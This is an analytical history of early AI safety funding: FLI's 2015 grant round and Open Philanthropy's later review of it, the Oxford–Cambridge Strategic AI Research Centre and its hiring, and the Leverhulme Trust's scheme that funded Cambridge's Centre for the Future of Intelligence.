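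Open Philanthropy answered the general charge by saying that the panel had consistently judged proposals on quality, without unduly favouring either mainstream academics or the existing AI safety field. Its staff were better placed than most to know, since they had read the proposals and attended the final meeting. But they were hardly neutral, because they had friends among the applicants, Open Philanthropy had its own money in the round, and FLI's staff reviewed the text before publication. The praise is more believable because Open Philanthropy criticises FLI quite freely in the same document, including for failing to draw attention to certain problems. However, the document does not discuss the award to FHI and CSER separately.

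Open Philanthropy's ties to FHI probably made little difference to that award. It gave money so that FLI could fund more projects, and at the June meeting its representatives concentrated on the proposals whose funding depended on its contribution. Musk's $6 million could have covered the centre's $1.5 million award, but the extra money left up to $5.7 million for everyone else instead of $4.5 million.

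Open Philanthropy's online copy of the 2015 account no longer includes the list of relationships, but GiveWell's copy does. According to its *Relationship Disclosure Policy*, Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing such ties in August 2017 and removed most of the old disclosures, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. It still requires staff to declare them internally. It also argues that refusing to fund anyone its staff know would mean missing some of the best opportunities, which is a fair point in a field as small as AI safety was in 2015. The organisation is now called Coefficient Giving, and its lawyers recommend how to handle a conflict. They can bring in an independent reviewer or require the person concerned to withdraw from the decision. FLI could easily have used either measure for the center grant.

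Nearly everything known about the judging comes from FLI and Open Philanthropy, and the independent criticism is about the wider field. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future have merged into one community, which sustains itself because its recruiting and research reinforce each other. They examine online forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions, and their main example of a funder is the FTX Future Fund of 2022. If they are right, a reviewer who has never met an applicant may still share all of the applicant's assumptions, and declaring friendships cannot solve that problem. Their argument is not evidence that anyone cheated in 2015.

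Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a much later article, makes a similar complaint. It warns that when funders and researchers live and work so close together, they may mistake groupthink for truth. It also allows that a tight network is unsurprising in a field that worked almost alone for close to a decade. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.)

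In 2015, FLI partly addressed this by having professors from outside the field review the proposals. They had no obvious reason to share FHI's assumptions, but people who did share them had already set the competition's aims.

### Small budgets and lost applicants

Some applicants also complained that they could not tell what kinds of research were eligible, which GiveWell thought somewhat inevitable with such a new topic. Others worried about who was on the panel.

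After the first round, FLI emailed the finalists that it expected projects costing $250,000 to win funding much more often than those costing $500,000, and projects costing $100,000 to win it more often still. "Please do whatever you can to lower your project's budget," it wrote. It suggested that they could apply for more money later if a small project went well.

This was candid, and it proved accurate, since only three project grants exceeded $250,000. But FLI was now asking applicants to write a full-length proposal for a good chance at perhaps a fifth of the advertised maximum. Several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing. They stayed, but some others with strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the rounds. Open Philanthropy never asked them why. It suspected that the small budgets had contributed, and that this might partly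 explain why so few winners worked in deep learning, the branch of AI then making the fastest progress.

The pressure probably helped insiders, even if nobody intended it to. A university laboratory has students to pay and can apply to other funders. Grace could fund a part-time researcher for more than a year with $58,010 from FHI and FLI together, and people who already thought AI safety was the most important problem in the world had good reason to accept such terms. In 2017, Open Philanthropy was surprised to find that many projects it had helped fund were running for three years on about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect a single graduate student to cost.

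FLI urged project applicants to cut their budgets but gave the joint centre $1.5 million, the top of the range for a centre grant. A centre with staff at two universities costs more than one professor's project, but the same sum would have paid for ten more project grants of average size. FLI has never explained publicly why the centre was worth more than those grants.

GiveWell blamed many of the difficulties on the tight schedule and a lack of planning, and thought FLI should have shown its messages to AI researchers before sending them. These problems are not very surprising, since this was a first competition and volunteers ran it.

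### What Open Philanthropy thought in 2017

Open Philanthropy reviewed the results a year and a half after the projects began. The review relies largely on the opinions of Lempel and Dewey. Dewey had by then left FHI to become Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, and he was assessing a competition that he had helped to run.

Dewey thought that four of the 37 projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine seemed good enough that Open Philanthropy might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without FLI's money. He and his colleagues doubted that Open Philanthropy would have wanted to fund the six projects on policy and strategy directly, and thought it somewhat likely that at least some of these would have gone ahead without FLI. They also thought that the people and organisations in the effective altruism community who received eight of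 the grants might well have done much the same work anyway.

The review does not name projects, to protect their reputations, but the joint centre was probably one of the six. If so, Open Philanthropy was unenthusiastic about the largest award of the round, even though one of its assessors had recently worked for the institute that won it. This counts slightly in Dewey's favour, but it is more awkward for FLI, which had set out to fund research that nobody else would support.

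These judgements don't deserve much weight. The staff had looked only briefly at the policy projects, had not evaluated any of the groups in depth, and said they had low confidence in their judgements, including the favourable ones. They were also asking what Open Philanthropy would have chosen to fund, and it could easily have passed over a good policy centre if it preferred technical research.

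They had somewhat firmer information about the eight projects that probably owed their grants to Open Philanthropy. Going by the first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers from the whole programme, and grantees had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy thought its contribution to those totals was probably small. Lempel believed the grant had been worth the money but was less sure it had been worth his time.

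Open Philanthropy had also become more worried about researchers who presented their existing work as AI safety, despite FLI's promise to reject such proposals. Its last criticism was that FLI, because of conditions on its own funding, issued each multi-year award as a series of one-year grants. This made it harder for the winners to plan their research, hire people and get their universities to approve the plans.

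## What did the Oxford–Cambridge centre win, and what did the money pay for?

FHI and CSER won $1.5 million to found the Strategic AI Research Centre, which would study how AI that outperforms people might change the world and what governments and others should do about it. The money paid for a few research jobs in Oxford and perhaps one or more in Cambridge. FHI named two people it had hired for the centre by the summer of 2016, and one of them soon left for DeepMind.

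### What the two institutes proposed

Bostrom led the project, and the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* lists no other investigator for it. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to develop it, according to his profile at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, *Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh*. He was well placed to help, since his CV shows that he had jobs at both FHI and CSER on 1 March 2015, when first proposals were due. He left FHI in April and was working only for CSER when the full proposal was due in May.

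FHI had far more staff to contribute, and several of them already worked on AI. CSER had a single researcher when the grant began, and its main assets were its founders' reputations and contacts. The two announcements of the grant reflect this imbalance. Oxford quoted three members of FHI and nobody from Cambridge, and predicted that the grant would make FHI the largest institute in the world working on smarter-than-human AI. CSER's announcement came two weeks later and ran to three short paragraphs. Neither university explained how the institutes would divide the work or the money.

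The Cambridge announcement, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015), quotes a sentence from the proposal's abstract. According to that sentence, the joint centre would focus on the long-term effects of AI, the "strategic implications" of systems that come to exceed human abilities in most domains, and the policies that could best reduce the risks. Such systems are very close to what Bostrom calls superintelligence. FHI uses "strategy" to cover questions such as whether AI developers should publish their work openly and whether doing so would make a dangerous race between them more likely.

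The two institutes chose AI far more advanced than self-driving cars as the centre's main subject. FLI gave priority to research with such AI in mind, but its call did not require a centre to study superhuman AI, and a centre could have applied its three policy questions to self-driving cars. The institutes presented policy as a way to reduce risk, whereas FLI also wanted a centre to consider whether a policy would hold back useful technology. The sentence that CSER quoted does not mention forecasting, although FLI had expected detailed forecasts to be part of a centre's main task. People connected with FHI did work on forecasts in 2016, when Katja Grace and two colleagues surveyed AI experts about their predictions, but FLI had funded Grace's project with a separate grant.

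Both universities described the centre's work as "policy and technical research", and one of its first jobs was for a specialist in the "control problem", the problem of keeping a very capable machine under human control. FLI's rules permitted this because centres could add to its list of questions. Some of the money for a policy centre therefore paid for machine learning research.

### A fifth of the whole round

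Oxford put the award at £1 million, and Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) reported $1.5 million, which was roughly the same sum at the time. The award was at the top of FLI's range for a centre and exceeded FLI's whole planned budget for policy.

The centre received between 21% and 23% of the money, depending on whether the total was the $7 million that the Future of Life Institute first announced or the $6.5 million given on its later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*. The other 36 awards averaged between $139,000 and $153,000, about a tenth of the centre's award.

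Two more FHI researchers won their own grants, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015). Owen Cotton-Barratt proposed to model which kinds of AI safety research should be funded first. Owain Evans wanted to teach machines to infer what people value from their choices, even though people procrastinate and plan badly. Sandberg says FHI researchers won $1.8 million in total from the round. That figure probably includes the entire centre grant, including whatever went to Cambridge, because subtracting the grant leaves $300,000, about the amount two project grants would total.

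At FHI's 2014 cost of £77,000 a year per person, a million pounds would pay for four researchers for three years, with a little left over. The field was so small that Oxford expected the money to create the world's largest group working in it.

The grant may also have paid part of Bostrom's salary, which would have left money for fewer researchers. His earlier funding was due to run out just before FLI's began. But FHI had other new income by then, and no published account shows which source paid its director.

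### Why yearly renewal made hiring awkward

Money from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) could support only fixed-term posts, and it was less secure than "three-year grant" suggests. FLI paid multi-year awards one year at a time and based each annual review on a progress report that it told applicants was "not pro-forma".

This creates a problem for anyone trying to hire, because people want contracts longer than a year and an employer has to honour them. FHI advertised three fellowships at the centre in December 2015, and it had filled two of them by the following summer. Suppose that a new fellow signed a two-year contract starting on 1 July 2016:

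| Grant year | Months of the contract | Had FLI approved the money when the contract began? |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 – August 2016 | 2 | Yes |
| September 2016 – August 2017 | 12 | Only after the first annual review |
| September 2017 – August 2018 | 10 | Only after the second annual review |

In this example, the university has promised 24 months of salary when the funder has approved money for two of them. If FLI let the centre carry over unspent money from its first year, the centre would have had a reserve, and slow recruitment would have made it larger. Otherwise FHI had to trust FLI to renew the grant, or be ready to pay the fellow from other funds. FHI had several funders, so it could take that risk more easily than a professor with one small grant. It could also have offered one-year contracts, but few good candidates would move to Oxford for a year.

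Open Philanthropy heard about these difficulties from Dewey and some of the grantees, and called them a minor lesson that did not noticeably change its opinion of the programme. That is reasonable for a funder asking whether the research was worth paying for, but the difficulties probably mattered more to researchers deciding whether to leave a more secure job.

### Whom Oxford hired

The best evidence of what the grant paid for is a job notice from December 2015, which Conn (2015) reposted on FLI's website in *The Future of Humanity Institute Is Hiring!* The notice offered four fellowships at FHI. Three were in the Strategic AI Research Centre, and the fourth was in a separate project on making decisions about catastrophic risks, funded by the European Research Council. FHI evidently kept the two funders' posts separate in the notice.

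The university legally employed the centre's staff, and according to the notice, all three fellowships were within FHI. The centre was mostly a name for a programme of work that two existing institutes shared, so its researchers' jobs depended on FHI and its funders.

Some of FHI's other vacancies give the length of the contract, which the December notice does not:

| Post at FHI | Advertised | Contract | Person appointed |
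|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow in AI safety | April 2015 | Two years | Not named |
| Fellow in AI, for the centre | December 2015 | Not stated | Jan Leike |
| Fellow in AI policy, for the centre | December 2015 | Not stated | Miles Brundage |
| Fellow in AI strategy, for the centre | December 2015 | Not stated | Not named |
| Research project manager | August 2016 | Two years | Carrick Flynn |

The Future of Humanity Institute (2016) reported in its summer update that it had hired Leike and Brundage "as part of the Strategic AI Research Center". They probably had two-year contracts, since FHI offered two years when it advertised for a project manager and later for a fellow in AI safety. A two-year contract from the middle of 2016 would also have ended just before the grant did.

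The pay was ordinary for a junior academic. *Research position on AI at Future of Humanity Institute* (Dewey, 2015) advertised the first job in the table at £30,434 to £37,394 a year. Dewey added that FHI hoped to get money for more posts like it. When he wrote this in April, he was also helping FLI run the competition that would supply the money.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) seems not to have filled the strategy fellowship in 2016. Its *Annual Review 2016* names the year's new researchers, and none has that title. Money was not the obstacle. When someone asked under FHI's post of the notice whether it was short of funds or people, FHI replied that recruitment was now its "biggest bottleneck". It estimated that British groups working on existential risk had raised about $10 million from outside the effective altruism community. It was also willing to appoint people without doctorates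 to its postdoctoral posts.

FHI did not connect this shortage with the jobs it was offering, but the terms probably didn't help. It wanted people who knew the latest machine learning, whom companies were also trying to hire, and it offered them roughly £35,000 for about two years, with no promise of anything afterwards. Leike, the first person to hold the grant's technical fellowship, held it for less than a year and had taken a job in industry, at DeepMind, by the time FHI wrote its review of 2016. He remained an FHI research associate, apparently unpaid, and his reasons for moving are not public.

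FHI as a whole grew by a third in 2016, to about 24 people, including associates and support staff. Most of that growth should not be credited to the FLI grant, because FHI raised £1.4 million in new pledges that year and had €2 million from the European Research Council. A donor, Luke Ding, had also offered to pay the philosopher William MacAskill's whole salary for five years, which was longer than FLI would pay for anyone. Flynn worked on AI policy, but FHI did not say whether the centre's grant paid him.

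In FHI's history, Sandberg's breakdown of its income up to 2016 does not mention FLI, even though the grant began in 2015. He may have counted FLI as a private donor, or he may have started from the centre's first full year, since he dates the centre to 2016. Either way, readers cannot use his figures to trace the £1 million from the funder to particular salaries.

### What happened at Cambridge

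It is less clear what the grant paid for at Cambridge. CSER planned to recruit a postdoctoral researcher in AI policy in the spring of 2016, according to *New Leverhulme Centre on the Future of AI*, a post from December 2015. With the three Oxford fellowships, this would have made four positions, which is about what the grant could afford. But CSER could have meant to pay the researcher from another grant.

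The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER, 2016) reported that it had grown from one researcher to eight between September 2015 and August 2016, the first year of FLI's grant. Yang Liu worked on decision theory for advanced AI, the subject closest to the new centre's. Shahar Avin was classifying the ways a global catastrophe might happen, while others studied biological risks or methods for spotting new dangers early. But CSER had also won £2.9 million for other research on technological risk, nearly three times what the two universities were sharing from FLI. Most of the seven new researchers must have depended on that money, and it is unclear whether the FLI grant paid for any of them.

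### What the researchers published

Leike's papers from 2016 are technical. One proposes a way to measure how much a learning system has explored its environment, and another, written with Evans and two others, deals with a system that is penalised for finding out how well it is doing. He also won a prize for the best student paper at a conference on uncertainty in AI, but the centre probably contributed little to that paper, since he had only just arrived. Stuart Armstrong and a researcher at DeepMind wrote FHI's most publicised AI paper of the year, on machines that people can safely interrupt. Armstrong's job title included the name of a different donor, Alexander Tamas, so the grant probably didn't pay for that paper either.

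Bostrom's own papers were closer to the proposal. He finished one on openness in AI development in April 2016. In December he, Flynn and the political scientist Allan Dafoe released a working paper on what a good policy for superintelligence would have to achieve. This was nearly the same as FLI's second question, which was about how to judge a policy. Bostrom would very likely have written on these subjects without FLI, because his book already had chapters on them.

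The clearest product of the collaboration began as a February 2017 workshop on how criminals and other "bad actors" might use AI. Brundage helped to organise it, and the annual review lists it as a joint Oxford–Cambridge event of the centre. People from Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had agreed to come. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017) records that Brundage was working that spring on a report of the workshop with an intern, Clare Lyle.

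The report came out in 2018 as *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, with Brundage and Avin as lead authors. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk says Avin presented it to the Cabinet Office, an American national laboratory and the Dutch embassy, among others. It was the sort of policy research FLI had asked for, and people at both universities had led it. But it dealt with attacks that were already possible or likely within a few years, such as automated fraud, and left out superhuman machines. The Oxford–Cambridge centre's greatest success was therefore on a subject quite different from the one in its abstract.

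The report helped Brundage become known, and the fellowship had given him about two years to work on AI policy when few universities had jobs in it. In that sense the grant helped create a career, though not an academic one. He joined OpenAI in 2018, the year the grant ended.

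## What did the Leverhulme Trust's new scheme reward, and what did it exclude?

The Leverhulme Trust is a British charity, founded in 1925 with money from the soap manufacturer Lord Leverhulme, that funds research in almost every academic subject. On 10 December 2014, six weeks before FLI issued its call for proposals, the Trust announced a competition to found research centres, offering each up to £10 million over ten years. That was about ten times what FHI and CSER would win from FLI, over a period more than three times as long.

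Applicants could choose their own subject. The Trust wanted bold research that combined several disciplines and dealt with something important to society, which suited the Cambridge group. But it did not fund advocacy or policy-driven research, and CSER's founders had publicly warned about the dangers of AI.

### Why the Trust liked risky research

The Leverhulme Trust (2015) said in its January newsletter that it hoped for "bold, 'disruptive' thinking" and a "step-change" in the understanding of a topic that mattered to contemporary societies. It expected each centre to draw on several disciplines, perhaps in new combinations, and to be able to become internationally known. It also mentioned its reputation for supporting research that was curiosity-driven and "perhaps somewhat higher risk".

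The Trust's director, Gordon Marshall, was a sociologist who had run the University of Reading and the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), the public funder of social science. He explained what the Trust wanted to fund in a talk at the University of Kent in October 2013, and a research manager there described the talk in a blog post, Fundermental's *Notes from Leverhulme Visit, October 2013* (2013). Marshall said the Trust was interested in exciting and robust work that the public research councils would not support because it was too risky or crossed too many disciplines, but did not want to be the "funder of last resort" for projects those councils had rejected. He warned against incremental research and "empire building", and said the Trust ignored citation scores and other signs of prestige.

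The Leverhulme Trust (2017) later explained this preference. It said that other funders could concern themselves with policy relevance, economic impact and public engagement, while it supported scholars whose projects were unlikely to get money elsewhere because of the risk. FLI told its own applicants much the same. CSER could cite its failed bid to the European Research Council as evidence that conventional funders were hard to persuade.

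Chris Thomas, who led the University of York's successful bid in the scheme's second round, told Inge (2019), in *My winning proposal*, that applicants should not play it safe with the Trust. Although winners tend to credit whatever they happened to do, his advice matches what Marshall had been saying for years.

Marshall also insisted that the Trust had no hidden agenda about subjects. A reader of the blog who had failed to win a fellowship in law was sceptical, having counted only two awards in law or socio-legal studies among about 350. The blogger replied that subjects with few applicants tend to receive few awards. Neither had the number of applications in law, so the count does not show whether the Trust was biased against the subject.

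### One bid from each university

Each university could make only one bid as the main applicant, so a group with an idea for a centre had to be chosen over colleagues at its own university before the Trust would consider its proposal.

The same blogger's *Picking Winners* (Fundermental, 2015) describes how this worked at one university, which it does not name but which was probably Kent. The research office advertised the scheme and gave academics a month and a half to send in three pages each. It then spent weeks answering their questions, including whether a film-maker was a staff cost and what "disruptive thinking" meant. When the blogger telephoned the Trust to ask what the phrase meant, its staff were surprised that anybody needed to ask, and said they meant "something out of the ordinary" that would change how people think and work.

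Ten groups sent in proposals. A panel from across the faculties had to compare subjects that had little in common and guess which the Trust would like, using rather thin guidelines. It chose one, and the blogger wrote to congratulate that group and console the other nine. The blogger resented having to "do the funder's work for them", but admitted that the prospect of so much money had brought ten new collaborations together.

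The complaint was fair, since in 2013 the Trust had 14 staff to handle about 4,000 applications a year, while the ESRC had 125 for about 800. If every university had sent ten proposals for centres, the Trust would have had to read many hundreds. The one-bid rule left most of that reading to the universities.

One university's experience cannot show how Cambridge chose its bid. But the rule was probably hardest on groups at large research universities, because they had more strong colleagues to compete against. At Cambridge, a philosopher whose centre had almost no staff might have faced physicists or biologists with whole laboratories.

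The rule applied only to the main applicant, so a university could lead its own bid and also join someone else's. Oxford could become a partner in a Cambridge centre without giving up its own chance of £10 million.

Universities had to consider cost as well as quality when choosing a bid, because they were also agreeing to subsidise it for up to ten years. Under the second-round rules in the University of Oxford's *Leverhulme Research Centres 2018 funding round*, the Trust paid no overheads and the host had to provide all the offices and workspace. Kent asked each group in its internal contest for that round to estimate what the university would have to contribute, according to the University of Kent's *Leverhulme Research Centres* (2017).

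The one-bid rule still holds for the next round, which opens in February 2027. The University of Bath's *Selection process for Leverhulme Centenary Centres* (2026) describes a contest lasting most of a year. A panel picks up to three teams, helps them develop their ideas and then chooses one. The University of Glasgow's *Leverhulme Centenary Research Centres 2027* lists three compulsory stages, beginning with a conversation with a research office.

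### No money for advocacy

In his talk at Kent, Marshall listed four kinds of work that the Trust would not fund:

- clinical medical research, which the Wellcome Trust already supported well
- policy-driven research, which he thought the government should pay for
- "advocacy" projects
- research with immediate commercial applications, which he left to industry

He added that the Trust had no interest in claims about "impact", the benefits outside universities that public funders ask applicants to predict.

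The Trust's more recent guidance words the same exclusions more carefully. *Research Leadership Awards Guidance for Applicants 2025* (2025) rules out policy-driven research meant mainly to gather evidence for "immediate policy initiatives", and any research "where advocacy is an explicit component". *Research Project Grants Guidance for Outline Applications 2025* (2025) excludes research that aims to influence current policy, and explains that other funders have plenty of money for such work. Both documents are for other schemes and date from ten years after the first centres, but they agree so closely with Marshall's talk that the policy has probably changed little.

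It is less certain how strictly the Trust applied these exclusions to the centres. The Oxford notice for the second round mentions only the medical one. *Restricted Call*, a notice of a later round from the Cambridge data science network C2D3, repeats the medical exclusion and refers applicants to the Trust's general list of research it does not fund. A cautious applicant in 2015 would have assumed that the whole list applied.

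The policy exclusion was the easier one for the Cambridge group to satisfy. FLI required its centre to work out which policies on AI were best, and the Trust could have seen the work proposed in a bid written for FLI as the government's job. But CSER was mainly interested in machines that might not exist for decades. If the Trust already ruled out "immediate" policy work, a study of superintelligence was less likely to be excluded than a study of the rules governments were beginning to write for self-driving cars.

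Advocacy was a bigger problem. Price had argued in the New York Times that people should take the danger seriously, and in January 2015, a month after the Trust announced its scheme, all three of CSER's founders signed FLI's open letter. CSER existed to reduce the risk of human extinction. An assessor could reasonably have suspected that a centre under the same people would set out to confirm what they had already argued in public.

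But the exclusion applied to the research, not to the researchers' opinions. A scientist who gives speeches about smoking can still do a proper study of tobacco. The obvious course for Price was to present the effects of AI as an open question and leave the campaigning to bodies such as FLI. He could do this without changing his mind, because his essay had claimed only that nobody had good reason to be confident that things would go well. That claim, if true, is a reason to do research, and researchers can accept it while assuming very little about what they will find.

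A bid for an AI safety centre also risked duplicating existing work. According to the blogger, a proposed centre had to be so new that it had no equivalent anywhere in the world. By the summer of 2015, FHI had been studying existential risk for ten years and CSER for nearly three, and FLI had just funded a joint centre on the long-term effects of AI. The Trust could easily have asked why anybody needed another, so a successful bid would have to cover a good deal that those groups did not.

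### Ten years of salaries, and no promise afterwards

At least 75% of a centre's money had to go on research staff, which, according to the University of Oxford notice, included research assistants, postgraduate students and replacement teachers for academics who joined the centre. The rest could cover travel, computing and other costs. These are the second-round rules, but the notice describes them as the Trust's usual categories, so they very likely applied to the first round too.

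The list does not mention a salary for the director. In its project grants, the Leverhulme Trust does not pay applicants' own salaries, but it offers to pay for replacement teaching if they have a continuing university job. If it treated centres the same way, the scheme suited Price, whose chair paid him, much better than Bostrom, who had to raise his salary from grants. A university could have used its own funds to pay a director who had no chair, but an internal panel would have had to consider that extra cost.

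With ten years of funding, a centre could offer a new researcher a contract of several years and still have money left for a successor. The Trust's second-round rules provided for a single review partway through, whereas FLI reviewed its grants every year.

The posts would still be fixed-term. Under the second-round rules, the Trust will not normally give a centre a further grant, and the centre's director or university must take the initiative if the centre is to continue after its award ends. The rules do not require the university to keep any of the staff.

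The Leverhulme Trust's Research Leadership Awards give an early-career academic up to £1 million to build a team. If the winner has no permanent post, the Trust expects the university to offer one by the end of the award. The same condition for a centre might have covered a dozen people instead of one, and few universities would have agreed to it ten years in advance. Still, the Trust seems not to have tried to obtain any permanent jobs this way with the centres.

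### The four winners

The Trust announced the results on 3 December 2015, almost a year after it had launched the scheme. The Leverhulme Trust (2016) introduced the four centres and their directors in its next newsletter:

| University | Director | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | Huw Price | The long-term impacts of artificial intelligence |
| Dundee | Sue Black | Forensic science |
| Liverpool | Andrew Cooper | The design of new materials at the atomic scale |
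| Sheffield | David Beerling | Climate change mitigation |

The Trust awarded £110 million in 2015. If that total includes the full value of these four centres, they accounted for more than a third of it.

The Leverhulme Trust described the bids as exceptionally good, according to the University of Dundee's *£10m award to establish Leverhulme Centre for Forensic Science at Dundee*, but it announced the winners without giving the number of bids or the stages of selection. The second round began with outline bids, and the first may have as well. The odds were long. If 60 universities had applied, which is an invented figure, four winners would be one in 15, and a group that had first competed with nine others at its own university would have started with a chance of about one in 150. By comparison, one in eight applicants to FLI won funding.

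The other winners suggest that the Trust did not object to research with a practical purpose. Black wanted to address what she called a "crisis" in forensic science, where there were gaps in the research behind methods such as fingerprinting and DNA analysis. She also wanted to restore the confidence of judges and the public. Liverpool's centre would share a building with industrial researchers, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *£10M Awarded for Leverhulme Centre in New Materials*.

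Sheffield is the closest comparison with Cambridge, because its centre's director, Beerling, was also warning of a global danger. The centre would test whether spreading crushed silicate rock on farmland could remove large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. The University of Sheffield (2015) announced it during the Paris climate conference and quoted Beerling as saying that climate change was a matter of justice between generations, and that it was risky to rely on emission cuts without studying alternatives. He also hoped to provide evidence for changing how people manage land. These aims come fairly close to advocacy and policy research, but the Trust funded the centre anyway. Most of the work would be computer models, laboratory experiments and field trials, any of which could show that the idea was bad. Philosophers who worried about superintelligence could not run field trials,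 so they had to find another way to show that they were doing research.

Price was the only one of the four directors from the humanities. When the Trust opened its second round, it said that many of the first bids had involved several disciplines but had framed their subjects mainly in terms of the physical and life sciences. It hoped that new bids would include the humanities and social sciences "more authentically". A philosopher's bid about a technology must therefore have been fairly unusual in 2015. This may have helped it, although the Trust expressed that hope only after choosing the first winners.

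## How did Cambridge shape its bid, and why did it win?

Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed a centre to study both the benefits and the dangers of AI. Its research would cover weapons that armies might soon use and machines that might one day outthink people. They developed the proposal at CSER with help from CRASSH, the Cambridge humanities centre that housed CSER. The Leverhulme Trust has published almost nothing about why it chose this bid, so any explanation must rely on the dates, the wording of the announcements and the Trust's usual funding preferences.

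### Who wrote the proposal

The published accounts are short and differ a little over who deserves the credit. In *New Leverhulme Centre on the Future of AI*, a post for supporters on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ó hÉigeartaigh described the proposal as "developed by us at CSER". CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015) credits CRASSH as well, and *Pioneering intelligent futures*, from Trinity College, Cambridge, where Price was a fellow, gives both centres "pivotal roles". Price gave CRASSH the most credit, saying in a 2015 University of Cambridge press release that such an ambitious proposal "could not have been achieved without CRASSH's vision and expertise".

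He did not explain what CRASSH had done. It probably helped with practical matters, since it was used to running projects across several departments and one of its administrators had been giving CSER some time since at least April 2014. In a fundraising brochure, CRASSH (2021) claimed to have been home to the early research that became the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence (CFI). The claim is fair, but it would be true of anything CSER did in those years.

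When the Trust announced its competition, Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh already had a design for a centre of roughly the right size. In April 2014 Ó hÉigeartaigh had told Beckstead that with about £5 million CSER would carry out the programme in a large grant application it had recently made, apparently the failed bid to the European Research Council. It would employ a full-time director, eight or nine postdoctoral researchers, a project manager and an administrator. The plan for CFI in December 2015 involved a similar staff, with an executive director to be hired first and then about ten postdocs.

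CSER estimated in 2014 that a postdoc cost £70,000 a year. At that rate, ten postdocs for ten years would cost £7 million, close to the three-quarters of the grant that the Trust wanted centres to spend on research staff. Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped that a grant of this length would allow talented people to expect lasting careers in the field, and he planned to raise longer-term funding as well.

The bid's subject changed more than its staffing. The earlier bid was for a programme on existential risk, and CSER's interests included climate change, disease and war. The new proposal was only about AI, but it covered many more questions about AI than CSER had.

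### Cambridge's one entry

Cambridge could enter only one bid, and it seems never to have explained publicly why it chose this one. It probably held an internal contest. The university advertised a later round as a "restricted call", according to C2D3, and kept the instructions for its own applicants behind a log-in.

The contest Fundermental described at another university had ended by mid-June 2015. If Cambridge kept to a similar timetable, its panel chose Price's bid before FLI announced its award to FHI and CSER on 1 July, and could not have counted that award in the bid's favour.

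The proposal did suit the university's priorities at the time. *Research Horizons*, the University of Cambridge's research magazine, lists digital humanities, big data and public policy among its strategic priorities. It argues that social scientists and computer scientists need to work together on the problems of a digital society, and gives CFI as a further example. But the magazine appeared after the award, when any university would have included a £10 million centre in its strategy, so it cannot show what the panel thought beforehand.

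Low cost may also have helped the bid. The host university had to provide the space, and a centre made up largely of philosophers and social scientists needs offices rather than laboratories. A rival bid from a science department could easily have cost the university more.

### Four universities

Price was to direct the centre, with Zoubin Ghahramani, Cambridge's Professor of Information Engineering, as his deputy. The centre would have "spokes" at Oxford under Bostrom, Imperial College London under Murray Shanahan and Berkeley under Stuart Russell (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015, *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*). The postdocs would be spread across all four universities and possibly others.

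Ghahramani was probably the most useful addition. He was a leading researcher in machine learning, which helped answer the obvious objection that a philosopher of time and truth shouldn't be running an institute on AI. He also sounded less alarmed than the founders of CSER. In the university's press release he mentioned programs that translate languages and drive cars, and said that people needed to understand "where this is all leading", which even a referee who thought superintelligence was nonsense could accept.

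Russell had co-written the textbook from which a large share of the world's students learn AI, so it was hard to dismiss his views as uninformed. He also believed that the arrival of human-level AI would be "the biggest event in human history". But his support was partly a result of FHI's own campaign to raise awareness of AI risk. Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead in 2014 that this campaign had led to Russell's active involvement.

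Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics, studied how brains and machines can produce intelligent behaviour. His work suited one of the proposal's subjects, different kinds of intelligence, in which neither Bostrom nor CSER had specialised.

Bostrom had the longest record in the subject and had written its best-known book. He was also the academic most associated with the idea that AI might destroy humanity, which could have been a problem with a funder that excluded advocacy. The university's press release does not name him and refers only to the Oxford Martin School, which FHI was part of. This omission may mean little, because the release does not name Shanahan either.

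The partners had their own reasons to join. In the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015), Bostrom expected the money to help FHI expand its own research, and he said he was thrilled that the Trust would support "this fledgling field".

### From risk to "opportunities and challenges"

CFI and the Strategic AI Research Centre had several leaders in common and won their money five months apart, but Cambridge described them quite differently:

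| | Strategic AI Research Centre | CFI |
|---|---|---|
| Which machines | AI that comes to exceed people in most domains | Present-day AI as well as AI at or above human level |
| Purpose | To understand the long-term effects and find policies that reduce the risks | To explore "opportunities and challenges", both short and long term |
| Type of research | Policy and technical | Philosophy, computer science, social science and cognitive science |
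| Topics named | The strategic implications of such systems | Kinds of intelligence, responsible development, autonomous weapons and drones |

Ó hÉigeartaigh listed the new topics in the university's press release and said the aim was to put CSER's concerns about high-level AI "in a broader context". The most immediate topic was autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's decision. Governments could ban or permit such weapons whether or not anyone built a superintelligence. Another topic, responsible development, covered how researchers and companies should behave while building AI.

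The topic of kinds of intelligence was more philosophical. A crow, a child and a chess program can each do things the others cannot, and it isn't obvious how to rank them. Anyone who predicts that machines will be "more intelligent" than people has to decide what this means, so the topic let the centre examine an assumption behind Bostrom's and Price's warnings. This was a good answer to the suspicion that the centre would only repeat its founders' beliefs.

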